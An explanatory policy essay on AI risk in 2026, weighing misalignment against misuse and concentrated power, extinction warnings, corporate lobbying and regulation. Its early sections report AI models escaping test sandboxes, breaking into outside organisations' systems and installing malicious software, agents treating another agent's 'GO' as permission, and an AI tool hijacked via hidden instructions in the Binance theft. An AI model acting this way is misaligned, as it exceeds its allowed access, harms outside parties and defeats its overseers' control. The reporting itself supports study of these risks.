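The misalignment researchers have stronger support in METR's review of that risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low in July, but their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its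 methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

The incidents also made Anthropic less certain, so its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

An argument that rests on limited capability weakens as models improve. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, the public version of the previous model, on tasks with checkable answers. Safeguards and alignment therefore have to improve at least as fast as capability to keep the risk from rising. The fall from 39% to 3.1% suggests they can improve quickly. Nobody has shown that a model which behaves well in a weakened sandbox would also behave well if it were capable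 of causing a catastrophe.

### Harm from AI that does as it is told

None of the 2026 intrusions is known to have killed or injured anyone. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, and all 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's malicious software probably belonged to security firms that scan new software for threats. Government agencies have done far more damage using much simpler systems. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud after using a risk-scoring system to help choose which parents to check. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, an innocent man, after face recognition software matched him to a shoplifter.

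The most serious allegations concern war. +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent only seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The army said such systems only help its analysts. If the report is right, the system's errors led to deaths because people chose to rely on it, and making it better at following instructions would not have helped.

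Progress on one kind of harm may not carry over to the other. Opus 5.5 rarely left its sandbox. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that, when tested as an agent without the usual product safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. It also handled requests about tracking and surveillance worse than Opus 5 in long conversations. A model can therefore get worse at refusing bad tasks even as it gets better at staying within the tasks it is given, which matters a lot if a few people control obedient AI.

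Counts from incident databases are hard to use for comparing the two kinds of harm. The best known database, the AI Incident Database, is public and draws mostly on news reports. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than the year before. Such a rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more news coverage of it. The count also gives one embarrassing chatbot reply the same weight as an incident involving thousands of false fraud accusations.

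Both kinds of harm go unreported, for different reasons. People whom an algorithm wrongly rejects for a job or a loan usually never learn of the mistake, so reporters never hear about many of the harms from deliberate use. Intrusions by AI can be just as hard to detect. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed its models breaking in, and the developer may have the only records. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of the Australian intrusion in August but told the government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

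Suppose a database contains 100 cases of harm from deliberate use and ten in which a system did something nobody asked for. If reporters hear about half of the first kind and a twentieth of the second, the true numbers are 200 each. If the fractions are reversed, the true numbers are 2,000 and 20. Nobody knows these fractions, so the ratio in a database can't settle which kind of harm is more common. Changes over time are little better as evidence, because one company's disclosure can prompt searches at all the others.

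The size of the known harms is more informative than the number of entries. At the end of 2026, deliberate use and negligence still accounted for far more of the known harm than misalignment did, as the critics would expect. The misalignment researchers forecast that misalignment's share would grow, and it did in 2026, but from almost nothing. A fairer test would count people harmed and money lost, using compulsory reporting or random audits instead of news stories.

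### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of the company's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

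Neither account fits the Binance robbery well. The AI tool was not pursuing a goal of its own, and its owner was the victim and did not use it to exploit anyone. Critics of concentrated power can fairly say that a company holding billions of dollars should have limited what outsiders could do through its software. Misalignment researchers can say that a reliable system would follow only authorised instructions. OpenAI's agents had a similar weakness when they treated another agent's "GO" as permission.

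Companies have made some progress in protecting models from hijacking. Anthropic tests whether outsiders can take control of a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads, and Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every such test the company reported. These tests are useful to both sides because a hijacked system can do great damage whether or not it has its own goals.

A database would probably record the theft as a single AI incident with a loss of $6.3 billion, more than the known cost of all the 2026 intrusions combined. AI's share of that loss depends on what the hackers would have done without the tool. If attackers this patient had a 70% chance of finding another way in, the tool accounts for 30% of the expected loss, or about $1.9 billion. If they had no other way in, the tool accounts for the full $6.3 billion.

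## Whether extinction warnings distract the public and serve the companies

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by 2030. Days later Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Companies don't usually describe their own products as dangerous, so some critics concluded that the warnings must benefit the companies.

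In experiments, extinction warnings did not consistently make people less worried about the harms AI does now. There is much less evidence about whether the warnings divert legislators' time, research funding or press coverage from those harms. Almost no one has tested whether they help to sell AI. AI companies do lobby in their own interest, but mostly for weak rules or none, and seldom for rules that would shut out small competitors.

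### Three claims that can be true separately

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes and rejects three versions of the charge that extinction warnings serve AI companies. He is a blogger who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, so he is not neutral. The first version is that the warnings distract the public, because news coverage of human extinction leaves less room for issues such as plagiarism and water use. The second is that they advertise the product, because an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. The third, which he thinks is the most popular, is that they lead to regulatory capture. If the public decides that only a few trusted companies can handle something so dangerous, those companies lose their competition.

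Barrett suspects that the companies want to avoid regulation. He thinks executives ask for national or global rules because such rules are hard to get, and in the meantime they don't have to restrain themselves. A company can't use the same warning both to bring about strict rules and to prevent them, so its lobbying should show which it is doing, if either.

### What the experiments found

The best evidence on distraction comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. It reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 American participants in February, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

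Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

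The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. P is the probability, corrected for the number of comparisons, of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
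| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction warnings crowded out other worries, the last seven changes should be negative. Six are positive, though only one of those is statistically clear. In the third experiment, participants in every group also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

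The exception was the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. The result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The third, larger experiment did not reproduce it, and a rough calculation from its published figures suggests that any fall was no more than about 0.2 points. Averaging the two experiments, weighted by size, gives a fall of about 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. A critic could still say that a small effect is possible, and that millions of people read such headlines for years, whereas these participants read five of them once.

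Ratings also don't require people to choose between dangers. Someone can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee can't spend the same hours on both rogue AI and hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to regulators' attention, funding and expertise. Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

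### Legislators, funders and newspapers

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. Its concern was with institutions. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the risk had by then come to the attention of the White House and Downing Street. Each side can cite what governments did next. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction.

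Funding for groups that work on present harms rose during the same period. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the league $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The foundation's grants to the DAIR Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. These figures cover only two recipients of one foundation, and nobody knows what the two would have received without the news coverage of extinction.

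The autumn of 2026 is a harder test of whether extinction warnings distract the public, because the warnings were louder than ever. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that Coxon's resignation jolted some lawmakers while senators from both parties were preparing a safety bill. But action on other harms continued. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms children (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). In November, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). These events would be surprising if extinction warnings were pushing everyday complaints about AI out of politics.

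It doesn't settle the matter, because both kinds of attention may have a common cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that ChatGPT explains the boom in AI investment more simply than talk of extinction does, and that the boom then gave people more reason to talk about extinction. Similarly, the July break-ins could have made everyone more interested in every kind of AI harm, which would hide some shift of attention from one kind to another.

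Measuring displacement also requires a choice between counts and shares. Suppose a newspaper runs 20 articles a week on AI, six of them on present harms. After a famous researcher resigns, it runs 40, ten of them on present harms. The share on present harms has fallen from 30% to 25%, but readers get four more such articles each week. A critic would cite the share, and Alexander would cite the count. The count seems the better measure when space for AI can grow, as it can in a newspaper. The share matters more when the total is fixed, as with a committee's hearing days.

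*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) shows that researchers can sort news coverage by type of harm, including existential risk. Researchers could do this week by week for newspapers and committee hearings, then compare the weeks after a sudden warning with the trend before it. Coxon's resignation would suit this kind of study well because editors and legislators could not have planned for it.

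### Which warnings make people act

Extinction warnings can crowd out jobs or children as a political cause only if they move people to act, and a message test from October 2025 suggests they do this poorly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

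Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. This method stops people from calling everything important, which was a weakness of the ratings in the Zurich experiments. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. Jobs did best, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds put it fourth.

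With only three messages per theme, wording can matter a lot. One badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. The method also ranks messages without showing whether any of them works, and it can't show whether hearing about extinction makes someone care less about jobs.

Trippenbach and colleagues worry about extinction themselves, but they recommend talking about jobs and children because this would create public demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. Present harms would then draw attention to extinction, which is the opposite of the distraction that critics of concentrated power describe. Their search data fit this. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the famous warnings of 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news spread of suicides linked to chatbots.

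That was before AI agents broke into real companies' systems. The test also gives little evidence of how people respond to a warning from someone who has just left the company in question. Congress, at least, did respond to Coxon.

### Sincere belief and good advertising

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the public has been too respectful of the AI industry. He says the industry set the terms of the debate by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines and promoting the myth of the lone genius whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that reporters then assumed the people who make the technology must know best. But he adds that the companies "now seem to believe this myth themselves".

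Barrett makes a similar concession. He cites the journalist Brian Merchant on "doom marketing", in which executives exaggerate AI's power to help and harm in order to attract investors and customers. But he also cites the computer scientist Cal Newport, who thinks the executives sincerely hold strange beliefs. So neither critic's argument depends on the executives lying, while Alexander spends most of his essay arguing that they aren't.

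Alexander first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. His main evidence is a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. This is strong evidence against the idea that companies made the fear up, but it has little bearing on whether they spread an existing fear because doing so is profitable. Alexander also says that company employees are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders, but the survey results he quotes don't compare the two groups.

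His examples vary in strength. He says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, although Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak freely. The people who gave up money are more persuasive examples. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and Coxon probably gave up millions at Anthropic. Few people would give up that much to promote a former employer's product. But their sacrifices are evidence of their own sincerity, and the critics are mainly talking about chief executives.

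The second argument is about one chief executive, Amodei. He was already discussing the danger of superintelligence in a 62-page recorded debate in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. That debate is very hard to explain as marketing. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they would cooperate. But not everyone shared his fears. According to a New Yorker report that Alexander quotes, when an adviser proposed a coalition of laboratories, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

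A sincere belief can also be profitable. Some investors may prefer a founder who is convinced that AI will transform the world and that careful people must build it first. The company can then hire people who share the founder's fear and use its caution to attract nervous customers. Alexander's evidence from 2013 shows where Amodei's belief came from, but not how much the belief has since earned Anthropic.

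Alexander's remaining argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". The warnings have certainly hurt the companies in some ways, since they angered voters and encouraged legislators to write bills. But two months after Amodei's essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, so they can't have done enormous harm to its business. The essay's timing proves little either way. It looks like promotion because it came shortly before a share sale, but it also came shortly after a series of break-ins and a public resignation, so it may have been a reaction to them.

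Barrett proposes a test: if Amodei believes that developers must slow down, he should slow down his own company. But a refusal would be weak evidence of insincerity, because a sincere executive might also refuse for fear that rivals would overtake him, which is the arms race Amodei described in 2017. A better test of sincerity is whether executives take precautions that would barely slow their companies down, such as sealing test environments properly. In 2026 several companies had neglected such precautions.

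An experiment could test whether extinction warnings help AI companies sell their products. Researchers could show several hundred people who buy software for businesses the same description of an AI product, adding for half of them a statement by the chief executive that later versions might kill everyone. If that half would pay more for the product, the warnings are good advertising, whatever the motive behind them.

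### How rules can help the firms they restrain

A rule that costs every company the same amount can protect the large ones. Suppose a rule requires $50 million of testing a year. Anthropic, with annualised revenue of about $65 billion in September 2026, would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on the tests, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's proposals would bring accusations that they protect large companies.

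The proposals don't fit the accusation well. Anthropic's public framework would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, by developers that either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* counts four or five such companies, including Anthropic. The start-up in the example would pay nothing. If a challenger reached the limit by spending $1 billion on research, its costs would rise by 5%. Anthropic also praised SB 53, a California law on AI safety transparency, for exempting smaller companies.

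Companies can also benefit from regulation without keeping competitors out. They can support a weak national law that overrides stricter state laws, or make inspectors depend on the firms they inspect. Either would reduce safety, which should worry people who fear misaligned AI at least as much as it worries critics of corporate power. The AI researcher Richard Ngo complained in the discussion of *AI regulation is unsafe* that people who want regulation to prevent extinction had hardly thought about how regulatory capture might defeat that purpose.

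### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It would have let the Commerce Department stop a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, and had to involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. As far as anyone knows, none of the 2026 break-ins injured anybody, so to stop a similar one under the bill, the government would have had to show that more than $1 billion in damage was at stake.

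The angriest critics were safety advocates. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators to examine AI companies, but Anthropic's set no standards for the evaluators, let them certify themselves, and let the companies pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

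The court would have had to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, but it would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards later, so only Congress could have tightened the rules. But Hashim credits it with better provisions than its rival on security and automated AI research.

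The Miami Herald reported that in June the company had asked Congress not to override state rules without a "rigorous" federal law. A law with self-certified inspectors does not seem to meet that standard.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned one existing proposal into legal language and left out newer ideas, such as pacing. He said the company had taken the damage thresholds from California law, and promised to narrow the wording on state laws. He also argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, agrees that such abuse is a real danger but thinks the government must be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with AI can't be undone. He suspects that Anthropic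 put its business interests first.

Amodei gave his own account in an early December post, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) carries in Chinese translation. He accepted responsibility, agreed that the section on state laws was too broad, and said he had not read the draft because it was never a serious attempt to pass a bill. He also argued that officials who can block models at will may become lax, while those who must justify themselves to a judge have to work carefully. That is a reasonable argument for involving courts, but it doesn't justify having the judge weigh the developer's losses and not the victims'.

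Amodei conceded in the same post that Anthropic isn't free of bias. He promised the company would support mandatory testing, employee-level access for evaluators, and federal rules that mainly set a minimum for the states.

### Money in the midterms

Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The best-known one in AI is Leading the Future, which started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It wanted a single federal law in place of state rules. According to Gage, one of the group's beliefs is that regulation entrenches incumbents. This is the capture argument, but Brockman, who helped fund the group, is president of one of the largest incumbents.

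Gage reports that super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections by 6 November. Groups that favour safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million of this, more than the $27.9 million spent by the Leading the Future network and its allies. Anthropic backs one of the safety groups, Public First.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who had written a state AI safety bill, lost in June. The two main networks had spent $21.3 million for and against him, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. The winner, Micah Lasher, later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. By autumn, Conway regretted his donation to Leading the Future, Brockman had withdrawn a further $25 million after protests from OpenAI's staff, and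 the group had given $200,000 to help a congressman who had co-sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) finds that in competitive races most of the money from crypto and AI groups went to losing candidates. All 11 candidates whom two of the opposing groups targeted also lost, but Democrats won both houses of Congress, and a group that attacks Republicans in a good year for Democrats will usually look effective.

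These results weaken the claim that AI companies can simply buy policy. The worry about concentrated power remains, because some of the safety money came from Anthropic and from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Voters who wanted stricter rules got help from people the AI boom had made rich, and they might not always have that help.

### What record each motive predicts

Companies' motives are hidden, but their positions on particular bills are not. Each explanation of the warnings predicts a different record.

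| Why companies warn of extinction | What their record should show | What it showed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| They are worried | The same warnings before there was money in it, and support for rules that would bind them | Amodei's warnings go back to 2013; Anthropic backed state safety bills but drafted a weak federal one |
| Warnings sell AI | More warnings before launches and share sales, and fewer when customers leave | Hardly anyone has measured this |
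| They want rules that keep rivals out | Opposition to exemptions for small firms | Anthropic supported such exemptions |
| They want to avoid strict rules | Public calls for regulation, with private support for weak bills or for opponents of regulation | Altman endorsed a slowdown while Brockman had funded Leading the Future; Anthropic's draft fits in part |

The industry's overall record is therefore closer to Barrett's suspicion than to the popular story about shutting out competitors, but companies differ. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic and Encode supported a safety bill in the state, while OpenAI objected to the bill's language on AI. A few months later, Encode's lawyer said that Anthropic's federal draft made him "viscerally angry".

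For Anthropic, the evidence nearly cancels out. Two simple hypotheses are that it mainly wants effective rules and that it mainly wants to protect itself. Suppose a company that mainly wants effective rules had a 20% chance of circulating such a weak draft, out of political caution or carelessness, and a self-protective company had a 50% chance. The likelihood ratio would be 2.5 in favour of self-protection. If their chances of backing the Massachusetts bill against their competitors were 60% and 30% respectively, the ratio would halve to 1.25. Someone who began at even odds would end up 56% confident that Anthropic mainly wants to protect itself.

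A company's position on a bill does not always reveal its motives. Amodei says that in 2024 he spent weeks negotiating changes to SB 1047, an ambitious California safety bill, because he thought it had no chance unless at least one large company stopped opposing it. A pragmatist who wanted the strongest law available would have done the same, and so would an executive who wanted a weaker law. A company also gives up nothing by supporting a bill that is certain to fail. Companies' positions on strict bills with a real chance of passing are better evidence, and the Congress that meets in January 2027 may produce some of these bills. If Anthropic then supports licensed evaluators and letting states go further than federal law, Amodei will have kept his promise to the company's disadvantage. If it finds a reason to oppose each such bill as the vote approaches, his critics will have much better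 evidence than a leaked draft.

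## Which kinds of regulation work

Few rules for AI developers have been in force long enough to show whether they work. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 has no penalties. New York's safety law takes effect only in January 2027, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. Both groups want several of the same rules, so the success of those rules wouldn't show which group is right. The groups disagree most about competition. Critics of concentrated power want more competing developers and no deals between them, but slowing AI development is hard unless those developers slow down together.

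### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and make sure the models don't break into outside systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent auditor should check again. A committee of independent board members should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Microsoft and Amazon, the two largest cloud companies, did not sign.

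The accord gave no dates. The companies agreed on some in early December with the administration's AI task force, which had adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Neither the accord nor the December agreement sets a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

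A company that misses these dates breaks no law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Neither group of critics expects much from promises without penalties, so a failure of the accord would not support one group over the other. Meeting the deadlines would be only weak evidence that the accord changes how companies behave, since they can easily form a team and sign a contract with an auditor. If companies had a 95% chance of meeting the deadlines when the accord changes their behaviour, and an 85% chance when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.1. It would be much better evidence if an auditor's report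 delayed a model the company wanted to release.

Companies' record on earlier voluntary commitments gives some idea of what to expect from new ones. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their commitments to the Biden administration. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for protecting models from theft. The scores relied on what companies had disclosed, so some may have done more than their scores suggest.

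Companies sometimes hold back a model without any law requiring it. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it, and its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) appeared the day before the accord was signed, so the accord deserves little credit for the decision. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited about a month longer for a new model. That delay was a small sacrifice after a summer of embarrassing break-ins, and it is poor evidence that a company would accept a delay of a year.

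### Transparency laws and honest auditors

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers. In mid-2025 the AI Futures Project had counted no laws against catastrophic misalignment, so legislators may have moved faster than it expected. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its September rate.

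In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's published framework called for. OpenAI denied the accusation and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. A law that holds companies to their own safety plans gives them a reason to write vaguer plans.

The definition of an incident is another weak point. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a developer could argue that it need not report a similar one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such definitions determine whether anyone can enforce a rule.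 Four years after Congress told operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, the definition of a reportable attack was still unsettled.

New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines for developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic. But the Commission has had the power to impose them only since 2 August 2026, and its first fine under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, came two years after it opened the case. At that speed, the first large fine for an AI developer would come in the second half of 2028.

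The AI Act also contains the kind of rule the AI Now Institute prefers. Since February 2025, the Act has banned some uses outright, including social scoring and most emotion recognition at work. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the requirements for other high-risk uses, such as hiring software, by up to 16 months. Critics of concentrated power therefore have reason to complain that protection against the harms they care about most has been delayed.

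Outside audits are popular with both groups, and there is good evidence on what makes auditors honest. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) report an experiment in which the regulator assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

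Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, as in Gujarat's old system of pollution audits. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the government could improve this cheaply by assigning the auditors and paying them from a fee on all developers. Auditing AI is harder than measuring smoke, because nobody can recheck a judgement about alignment with an instrument. Lenient judgements are therefore harder to catch, which makes the auditors' independence more important.

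If honest audits reduced harm, critics of concentrated power and misalignment researchers would both have been right to ask for them. The audits' findings could still favor one group's view over the other's. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that companies publish information about how far they have automated their own research. Both groups could support this, and the figures would help show whether AI research is speeding itself up.

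### Permission to release a model

A licence works like approval for a new drug, in that the developer submits the model and the government can refuse to approve it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argues for mandatory testing of this kind and describes political institutions as very slow.

A June executive order called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this is licensing in practice. In early November,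 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

The withdrawal showed that the US government can take a leading model off the market with powers it already has. It is weaker evidence about safety because, without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether officials found a danger, whether Anthropic fixed it in those 19 days, or whether Anthropic's bad relations with the administration played a part. Both groups have reason to dislike this, since critics of concentrated power expect officials to reward friendly companies, and the AI Futures Project worries about governments using safety rules to punish companies they don't like.

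Sacks opposes any formal licensing agency, which he calls "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he predicts long queues and a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same limits. The size of that disadvantage depends on the wait. Anthropic's models have recently gained 29 points a year on the company's capabilities index, so a 30-day wait would delay about 2.4 points of progress. The best Chinese models are some months behind, so that delay would not remove the American lead, but a year-long queue could.

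The opposite failure is an agency too small to stop anything. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a plan that would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to evaluate every leading model without giving it the power to block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Such a rule would only constrain developers if CAISI had enough staff and tools to finish its evaluations on time.

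Release licences also don't cover what models do before release, a gap that neither Sacks nor the institute mentions. The 2026 intrusions happened during companies' own tests, so a rule that applies only at release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A model that helps to automate AI research also does so inside the company, possibly months before release. This limitation is serious for misalignment researchers, but it matters less to a critic who worries about what employers and police forces do with a finished product.

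### Limits on who gets access

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, by which they mean keeping powerful models in few hands. They argue that the cost of licences and security rules favours large companies, so fewer developers survive and more of the economy comes to depend on the same few models. A flaw in one of these models then affects everyone at once, and fewer outsiders can study the models or build defences with them. They conclude that society becomes less resilient, even if each model is somewhat safer.

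They also object on principle, arguing that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think forecasts of AI catastrophe are such beliefs. But they accept that there is a real dilemma, because spreading open models makes society more resilient if AI is a normal technology and could release something uncontrollable if it isn't.

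The AI Futures Project replies that hardly anyone wants to ban open models while leaving companies unregulated. Most proposals restrict large companies or rely on treaties between governments, and many exempt open projects. It expects corporate models to become dangerous long before open ones do, so restricting the companies would reduce both the risk of misalignment and the concentration of power, and might help open developers compete.

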